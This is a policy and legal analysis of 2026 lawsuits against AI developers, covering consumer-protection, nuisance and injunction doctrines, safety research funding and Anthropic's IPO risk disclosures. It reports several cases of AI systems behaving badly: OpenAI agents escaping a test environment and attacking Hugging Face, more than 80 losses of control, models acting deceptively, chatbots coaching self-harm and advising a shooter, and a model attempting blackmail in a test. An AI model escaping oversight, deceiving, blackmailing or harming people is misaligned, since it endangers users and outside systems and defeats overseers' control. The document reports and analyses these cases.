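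Congress could act on AI when the subject was more familiar. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill with protections for households against the cost of powering data centres. The leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the defence bill, which passes every year and so gives supporters of the limits a way to enact them. No such bill was available for audits or shutdown orders, and any proposal that Congress had not passed by 3 January would expire and have to be reintroduced.

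## Lawsuits built on the companies' own warnings, June to December 2026

While Congress debated new laws, state officials and nonprofit groups asked judges to restrain AI developers under existing ones. They often used warnings from the companies' own executives and employees as evidence. By mid-November, no judge had decided whether any of the allegations were true.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main allegation | Order sought |
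|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI sold a dangerous chatbot as safe | End the deception; since September, also build no new models without outside approval |
| October | Eight states | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Build no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure their alignment |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | The companies build systems that they know they can't control | Freeze development of more advanced models |
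| 16 November | California | OpenAI | OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards | Monitor models and test them in secure environments |

### Florida's case against ChatGPT

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four are under the state's consumer protection law, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers while knowing that it gave false and dangerous advice. Many of his examples are deaths like Adam Raine's. He also alleges that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 learned from ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the shooting, how to operate his handgun.

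A product can be defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In their defective design claim, the state's lawyers counted human extinction among ChatGPT's dangers because Altman and OpenAI had warned about it. That warning is weak support for the claim because Altman was talking about machines smarter than people. Explaining why a chatbot shouldn't advise a gunman doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, and the deaths support the claim much better.

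OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to Wise Sports Radio's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI also tried to have Florida's lawsuit heard in federal court. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Florida called the company's arguments for this "frivolous". In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court in Highlands County.

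On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six requests. The broadest would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. The others would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and restrict data collection from children under 13. They would also stop the company from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, giving it false human attributes, or using it to prolong conversations.

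The state's lawyers cited Jacob Coxon's resignation and a series of attacks by OpenAI's agents. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the lawyers called the motion a rare case in which the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction against them. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, alluding to Odysseus, whose sailors bound him so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

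Altman had agreed two weeks earlier that "we need to pace the frontier", but he was responding to a proposal for the whole industry, whereas the motion asked the court to make OpenAI alone seek permission. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already paused training of its most capable models and that policy should apply to the entire industry. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

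### Eight more states

The eight states that sued in October accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

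The states want financial penalties, and Hindustan Times reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The harm they allege doesn't easily support that request. Judges normally limit an injunction to the kind of conduct that broke the law, and developing self-improving models is different from offering a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager. The states could reasonably argue that a company unable to align its chatbot should not let AI systems design their successors, but a judge would want evidence that a company that failed to align its chatbot is likely to fail with self-improving models too.

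The wording is also a problem, because a company that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court and so has to know exactly what the order forbids. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order did not explain what the laboratory had to do. "Aligned with human values" is vaguer, and nobody has a test that would show whether OpenAI had complied.

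### The nonprofits ask for a freeze

The four groups that sued on 12 November were Public Citizen, a consumer organisation; the Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The fund's director, Phil Aroneanu, also leads Irreplaceable's campaign for a nationwide freeze. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the four groups.

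The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of increasingly advanced models that can escape human control. Their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, alleges that AI agents have hacked private companies, entered government databases and submitted a false police report. But the plaintiffs rely mainly on the allegation, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Platkin said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action".

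Meta declined to comment, and the other four companies did not immediately respond.

### California rejects the talk of "rogue" AI

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a complaint in the same San Francisco court with a very different account of the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete a task. He says the company removed their protections for testing, put them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, all while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

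OpenAI's own report supports some of this, since its employees noticed unauthorised internet access in May. Bonta also had new information from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, so he can't tell how serious most of the incidents were.

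Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. He also wants civil penalties and any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct. Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published detailed reports about the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

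The nonprofits' case and Bonta's could weaken each other. The nonprofits allege that no company can reliably control its models, in which case better monitoring may not be enough. Bonta alleges that the attack happened because OpenAI tested carelessly, and a judge who agrees may see little reason to halt all advanced development. OpenAI could therefore quote California against the nonprofits. Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but he could win without proving them right.

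### California's Unfair Competition Law

Both San Francisco cases depend on a broad statute that prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

- An *unlawful* practice is one that breaks almost any other law. The plaintiff borrows the other law's rule and uses this statute's remedies, often even if the other law doesn't let private parties sue.
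- An *unfair* practice can be legal in every other respect. California courts haven't settled on one test. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others ask whether it violates a policy that the legislature has put into a statute.
- A *fraudulent* practice is one likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a particular person believed it.

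Bonta's allegations about OpenAI's safety assurances fit the fraudulent branch, and his allegations about access to other organisations' systems fit the unlawful one. The nonprofits' reference to a state policy of promoting safe frontier AI fits the unfair branch best. They can cite a statute, SB 53, even though only the attorney general can collect its fines.

The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that the state lost anything. Until 2004, anyone else could also sue without showing a loss, and some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then limited private suits to people who have suffered an injury and lost money or property. This is why the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work.

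They can rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2023. An association of doctors objected to the insurer Aetna's policy of discouraging them from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent more than 200 hours investigating the policy and advising members. The court held that this time could count as lost money or property, as long as the association spent it responding to a threat to its existing mission and not preparing to sue.

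Some plaintiffs may meet the condition about an existing mission more easily than others. The Heat Initiative can argue that dealing with advanced AI took staff away from protecting children online. A group whose mission is to oppose advanced AI has a harder time showing that this work took its staff away from anything else. In federal court all four plaintiffs would probably fail, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't create standing by choosing to spend money opposing something.

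Private plaintiffs can obtain injunctions and get back what a company took from them, but they can't win damages or civil penalties. That limit hardly matters to groups that want a freeze. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, OpenAI's foundation and its company would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

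### Public nuisance, from lead paint to AI agents

Traditional examples of a public nuisance are a blocked road and a factory that fills a town with smoke. California law requires the harm to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and judges ask whether it is substantial and unreasonable. Bonta argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing. Public officials can sue to have a nuisance removed, but a private plaintiff normally has to show a special injury that the rest of the public did not suffer. The nonprofits may get around that rule by pleading the nuisance as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

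The plaintiffs' best precedent is a lead paint case. Ten California cities and counties sued former paint makers over lead paint that was poisoning children in old houses. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability against three companies because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Old company and industry documents helped prove what they had known. The companies had to pay for removing paint before it poisoned more children, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

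In that case, selling a legal product counted as a nuisance because the company knew it was hazardous, and the nonprofits want to make the same argument about frontier AI. But the makers of lead paint knew about an existing hazard, and doctors could already measure the harm it had done to children. Much of what AI executives have said is about a possible future hazard.

Opioid cases are less encouraging for plaintiffs. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its pills after selling them. That year a California judge also ruled for several opioid manufacturers because local governments had not proved that misleading marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions. Other opioid cases succeeded. In San Francisco's case, for example, a federal judge held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable in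 2022 for filling suspicious prescriptions.

Control is a bigger problem for Florida than for California. A gunman who asks ChatGPT about his weapon is using a product OpenAI has already put on the market, much as a patient takes a pill the drug company has already sold. OpenAI can argue that the gunman caused the deaths. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, came from OpenAI's own testing environment, and no customer was involved. That is more like the leaking factory than the opioid cases.

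A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI has said that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but under this law that does not excuse the company. OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. It might also dispute whether the law applies, because the text refers to harm to "the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the state.

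### Getting an injunction before trial

These cases could take years, so an early injunction may matter more than the final judgment. In deciding whether to grant one, a California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If public officials sue under a statute that provides for injunctions and show a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

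OpenAI would find it hard to show that having to monitor its tests would cause it grave damage, especially as it says it already monitors them. Five companies ordered to stop developing their main products could easily show such damage. The nonprofits also don't get the presumption, because they are private plaintiffs.

Florida's traditional test is closer to the federal one that Musk failed in 2025. Some of Musk's evidence was hearsay and media reports, in some cases contradicted by sworn declarations, and this weakened his motion, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*. The Florida Attorney General took much of his account of Altman's conduct from a New Yorker article. A complaint can rely on journalism because it only has to set out the allegations, but a judge asked to stop a company's research will want documents and witnesses. OpenAI's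 own reports about its agents would be much better evidence than the article.

### One remark, from 2015 to 2026

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI announced its founding, Altman said in an interview that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that people would create great companies with machine learning in the meantime. Tamlyn Hunt quoted this wording ten years later in a Scientific American article about his suit in Hawaii. He thought Altman was probably joking.

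Lawyers were citing the remark by June 2023, in a proposed class action over personal data. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that the anonymous plaintiffs presented it as evidence that OpenAI disregarded the danger, and asked for a temporary freeze on the company's products until it adopted safeguards. They also claimed that over half of surveyed AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, which exaggerated the result of the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The plaintiffs withdrew the case that September.

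Florida's lawyers cited the remark in 2026 as evidence that Altman knew about the danger and did not care. They left out "sort of" and wrote that such a cavalier attitude was "no joke". Their footnote cites a 2015 Future of Life Institute post whose title mentions that Altman was investing in AI safety research, which makes him look considerably less cavalier. Five months later, the nonprofits quoted the same remark in San Francisco.

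### What the warnings can prove

Courts generally exclude hearsay, but a party's own statement is an exception. Florida sued Altman personally, so it can use his words against him. The nonprofits sued only companies, and Altman was not speaking for OpenAI before it existed. They can still argue that OpenAI knows what its chief executive believes. His words are harder to use against Google or Meta because he has never run either company.

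What the companies knew matters to several of the claims. Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Lead paint makers lost in court because of what they actually knew. Executives who have publicly predicted disaster can't easily testify that they never considered it.

Warnings can also help to prove that a harm was foreseeable, but only if they describe that kind of harm. Altman's prediction about the end of the world is weak evidence that OpenAI should have expected its agents to attack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General has better evidence in OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Likewise, Florida's lawyers quote a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. In a case about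 a shooting, that acknowledgement is more useful against OpenAI than Altman's statements about extinction.

According to Boston 25 News, the nonprofits cite Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Musk's comment that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". These warnings don't prove that a catastrophe is likely. Amodei's estimate is his personal judgement, and it leaves a 3 in 4 chance that things go well. It also doesn't show how much difference one company makes to the risk. If, for illustration, the risk were 25% and stopping Anthropic would reduce it to 24%, the case for stopping Anthropic would rest on that one percentage point. Anthropic would probably reply that stopping it would increase the danger by giving a less careful competitor the lead.

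The companies' warnings can't prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide or shooting, so the plaintiffs need other evidence of causation, such as the user's conversations with it.

Public warnings can even help a defendant. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT, and OpenAI can reply that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the dangers of AI in public for years. That defense is limited, because a parent who hears Altman talk about human extinction doesn't learn that a chatbot may discuss methods of suicide with a child. And if a company calls its technology dangerous in one place and its product safe in another, the state can use the two statements to support a claim of deception.

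### Harm that has not happened yet

Hunt's case in Hawaii failed because he could allege only that AI might harm him. Today's plaintiffs can point to people who have died and to computer systems that AI agents have entered. Courts can also stop a nuisance from getting worse before every injury has occurred, as the lead paint case shows.

But a past injury justifies a court order only against conduct that might repeat it. The attack on Hugging Face supports California's request for secure testing, because the same failure could happen again. It is much weaker support for a nationwide freeze, which the nonprofits justify by the risk of a permanent loss of control, something that has never happened. To infer that risk from the attack, a judge would have to accept three predictions that experts disagree about: that future models will be capable enough to cause such a loss, that companies will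 fail to align them, and that society will be unable to recover.

### Whether judges should make AI policy

OpenAI told the Hawaii court in 2025 that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American. Similar arguments have worked for other defendants. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers and asked a judge to order safer designs, but a Florida appeals court rejected the suit in 2001 as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. California judges can also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job.

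California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 requires much less than that bill would have, so companies can argue that a judge should not impose what the political process rejected. The plaintiffs can reply that SB 53 does not permit anyone to create a nuisance. Under California precedent, a company is safe from an unfairness claim only if the legislature has actually permitted its conduct or barred suits over it.

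The privacy group EPIC replies more generally in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an exemption for AI. California Attorney General Bonta has taken the same position since at least 2025, when he issued advisories reminding AI companies of their duties under existing law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Judges have long applied old laws to new machines, and they would not excuse a chemical company from the law because its chemistry is complicated.

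This is more convincing for some orders than for others. A judge can tell OpenAI to log what its agents do and keep them off the internet, and can appoint an expert to check that it complies. Florida's request would require the judge to decide who may approve a new model, by what standard, and what happens if the approver is wrong. Members of Congress spent most of 2026 trying to write those rules.

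### Federal law and free speech

Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge found no "complete preemption", a rare doctrine that applies when a federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that a state claim about it counts as a federal one. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that particular claims conflict with federal law.

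That argument is weak for now because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. A new statute could strengthen it in the middle of a case. Several bills in Congress would override some state rules, and their exact wording would determine whether general laws on nuisance and deception survived. The plaintiffs have fought such an override for some time. Bonta opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. In March 2026 Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, complained that the White House's framework would leave almost no AI regulation in the United States, according to MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*.

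Companies have already challenged state AI rules on free speech grounds. In April 2026, Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that xAI accused the state of forcing it to speak and of discriminating by content and viewpoint. Florida's motion is the most vulnerable to this objection, because a ban on human-like language or on prolonging a conversation would control what ChatGPT writes. The early ruling in *Garcia* against a similar defence would help Florida, though it doesn't bind a court in Highlands County.

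California's case is much less vulnerable to a First Amendment defense, since breaking into a company's servers is not speech and the First Amendment does not protect a business that deceives its customers. A developer might argue that training a model is expression, which would raise the hardest questions for the nonprofits' freeze. Executives can't keep their warnings out of court on free speech grounds, because the US Supreme Court held in 1993 that the First Amendment allows people's words to be used as evidence of their motive or intent.

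xAI also accused Colorado of regulating companies outside its borders. Florida is vulnerable to the same complaint, because it wants a county court to control research that OpenAI does in California. It would be on firmer ground if it asked only to restrict the sale of ChatGPT to people in Florida.

### Orders that bind only some developers

Florida's request has the same weakness that the Hawaii court saw in Hunt's, because OpenAI would have to seek approval while its competitors carried on. The nonprofits reduced this problem by suing five companies together, but their suit leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every developer in China. If the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence first, freezing five companies might only change which developer gets there first.

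The plaintiffs have a good answer when the harm comes from the defendant's own conduct. A driver can't get out of a speeding ticket by pointing out that others were speeding too, and a computer network is safer if OpenAI's agents don't attack it, whatever Google does. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is therefore weak in the California case, although it would be a good reason for Bonta to investigate the other companies too.

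The answer does not work for a freeze, which is meant to keep anyone from building an uncontrollable system. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that delaying the five leaders is worthwhile even if others catch up. They could argue, for example, that the extra time would let researchers learn to control the models or let Congress pass a law that applies to everyone.

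## What the move changed for research, company statements and the warnings themselves

How much researchers could learn during a freeze depends on how many there are, who employs them and what their employers want to know. In 2016 a handful of donors paid for most work on AI safety. Governments have since started hiring safety researchers too, but AI companies have far more money and control access to the models.

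### Who pays for safety research

Britain gave its AI task force £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute that grew out of the task force had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That December it reported having tested more than 30 advanced models. The American institute started with about $10 million.

The British institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for work on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others had helped raise the total to £27 million, and the first round paid for about 60 projects. Alignment researchers could now apply to a government for money, although some of it came from companies whose products they might study.

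These sums are small next to what the companies spend. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing cost $7.33 billion in 2025. That is roughly 80 times the British institute's annual budget. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). If research takes about half of the company's computing power, as Kokotajlo told the Senate, safety gets about 3% of the total. At 2025 spending, that would be about $220 million, more than twice the British institute's annual budget. But one week may not be typical, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

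Outsiders' access has improved too. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools in October 2026. METR can publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI that summer, though Anthropic still chooses the categories and no law requires it to keep giving METR access.

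Paid auditing is growing, but mostly in laws and pledges rather than in audits carried out. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the September accord commits six companies to using outside auditors. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, has founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote such audits. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Accountants also depend on fees from the companies they audit. Congress created a board to inspect them only after the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud that its auditor had failed to stop.

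### Whether official testing narrows the field

Officials need results they can compare, which favours subjects with simple tests. A cyber test can check whether a model found a hidden file, and a biology test can compare its advice with an expert's. Nobody has an equally simple test for a model that behaves well only when it suspects someone is watching. Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that models' possible awareness of tests is a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, Wang and Soni reported. If researchers follow government contracts, they may neglect this problem, which matters most for loss of control.

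The British institute's record only partly supports that worry. It dropped bias and free speech from its remit in 2025, which narrowed official work. But its December 2025 report also covered models' ability to copy themselves and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and the Alignment Project pays for the kind of research the worry is about. Researchers can also learn a good deal about control from cyber tests, as METR did from its study of the Hugging Face transcripts.

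### Extinction as a risk factor

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing has to include a section on risk factors that explains concisely how each risk affects the company, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The LLM Public Offering* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers therefore had to present human extinction in its S-1 as something that could hurt shareholders. The company submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

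Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's had devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The wording is more informative than the page counts, because lawyers add risks freely. Anthropic wrote of concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It attributed those concerns to people "both within our organization" and outside it, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports. Evan Hubinger had written "we" in his public post seven weeks earlier. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger to sound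 like a normal business.

The more specific admissions are more useful. Anthropic said AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that its models help with its research. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This matters for the argument about racing, which is weaker if companies expect to pay for the disasters they cause. If a disaster cost more than a company's assets and insurance, other people would bear the rest. According to Zvi, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its models helped build their successors, and that it would not slow down alone.

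On 18 November, six days after the nonprofits sued it, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away, but the price is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect on a bet against the company, and Zvi joked that its shares and bonds would then perform identically.

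### Whether lawsuits punish candour

Three weeks before the public filing, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predicted in *Behind the Curtain* that there would be "countless court fights" drawing on a historic paper trail. One tracker already counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*. A lawyer who sees Altman's old remarks quoted in complaints may well advise executives to say less and engineers to put less in writing. If they follow that advice, regulators and the public will learn about problems later than they otherwise would.

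American law protects candour in some other fields. After a plane crash, people who sue for damages can't use the federal accident board's report as evidence. If a company fixes a hazard after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use the fix to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. No comparable rule protects a report on an AI incident, and the California Attorney General relied on OpenAI's disclosures in his complaint.

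Companies can also be sued over what they leave out. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or omits an important fact that the law requires, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The rules are looser for shares already trading. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, though a misleading half-truth does.

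The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that talking about existential risk had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. But a warning in a prospectus also has fairly few consequences for a company. Courts seldom uphold fraud claims based on the text of a cautionary disclosure, according to Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability*. A company can later argue that it told investors about the danger, though Levine (2026), in *Matt Levine's Money Stuff*, observes that this defence often fails because the disclosure was too vague.

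Companies are more exposed to lawsuits when they call a risk hypothetical after it has come true. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data "could" harm its business after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let the investors sue over the statement. Anthropic wrote that future models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* points out that Claude 4 had already attempted blackmail in May 2025. Anthropic could answer that this happened in an artificial test whose results it had published.

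Neely describes the eight states' deception claims against OpenAI as an attack on the company's reassurances about ChatGPT's safety, separate from whether the model is dangerous. A cautious lawyer would therefore allow general warnings and advise against specific promises. Anthropic's prospectus fits that advice. The company said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

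But companies were abandoning promises before the 2026 lawsuits. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and had since defined the capability thresholds for level four, though not the detailed warning signs it had promised. The lawsuits can't explain that change, and they don't explain why, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

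The lawsuits have not silenced executives either. Six days after the nonprofits sued OpenAI, Altman said that the race to build more powerful AI could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Amodei published another essay on pacing that month. But only a few weeks have passed, and people outside the companies can't know how many memos engineers have decided not to write.

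Anthropic told investors that the government might punish it for speaking out. *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek site Newsbeast that cites Politico, lists investigations, selective enforcement, and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions among the possible consequences of the company's public positions. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work is only a partial example, since that dispute began when the company refused to allow certain uses of Claude.

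A pending appeal could weaken the duties to disclose. On 29 December 2025 Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, challenged a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. It argues that the state is unconstitutionally forcing it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the appeals court tests the law:

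- Under *strict scrutiny*, which the company wants, few disclosure duties would survive.
- Under *intermediate scrutiny*, which the trial judge applied, the state must show a valid interest in the information. He refused to suspend the law, but companies could still use this standard to delay other laws.
- Under *rational basis* review, which California prefers, legislatures would have much more freedom to require disclosure.

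A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could also undo the transparency requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Misleading statements would still be illegal under fraud law, but a developer with no investors to inform could keep quiet about its risks.

### From probabilities to allegations

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Waiting ten years would do little to show whether that estimate is better than, say, a sceptic's 1%. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, and a safe decade would be only weak evidence for the sceptic, who gave it a 99% chance while Hubinger gave it at most 90%. At 90%, the result would favour the sceptic by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, which would hardly change an open-minded person's view.

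Legislators replaced such estimates with numbers of deaths and dollars, and state lawyers then made allegations about a company's past conduct. California's claim that OpenAI missed signs of an escape is much easier to check than Hubinger's forecast, because the agents left transcripts and employees can testify. A judge can also decide the claim without taking a position on superintelligence.

But the numerical thresholds hide differences in scale. SB 53 puts an incident that kills 51 people in the same category as the end of humanity. This is harmless when the law only decides which risks a company must plan for, but it matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 51 people is 0.005 expected deaths, while the same chance of killing eight billion people is 800,000.

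The meaning of "loss of control" has also weakened. California's complaint uses the term for more than 80 incidents during tests, after which OpenAI continued to operate and respond to subpoenas. Investigators can count such incidents, but using the same term for them can make an escape that engineers contain in an hour sound like the catastrophe researchers feared. People who hear of 80 harmless escapes may also conclude that the catastrophe would be harmless.

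Allegations about past conduct also leave out the argument that future systems will be more dangerous. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the suit's evidence about incidents credible and its existential claims speculative. In the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers answer "Not So Fast". The people who issued the original warnings asked for action before the first irreversible failure, which is what courts are least able to provide.

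### A wider coalition

In 2023 most of the prominent advocates of a pause were researchers or technology executives. The plaintiffs in the November suit, by contrast, include a consumer organisation and a child-safety group, and Irreplaceable's partners include nurses and climate campaigners. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is a former Republican strategist.

These groups agree that companies should answer for the harm they cause and that Congress should not cancel state laws without a strong replacement. They disagree about what counts as success. Age checks and better safeguards could satisfy a parent worried about chatbots but would not address recursive self-improvement. A nurse may want protection from automation even if every model is perfectly aligned. Kokotajlo suggested moving computing power from research to customers, which could slow the development of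 superintelligence but would leave the data centres running and might speed up automation.

Money divides the coalition too. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network that backs pro-safety candidates, and is also a defendant in the nonprofits' suit. It wants common rules that would let it keep working on frontier AI, while Irreplaceable wants all such work to stop.

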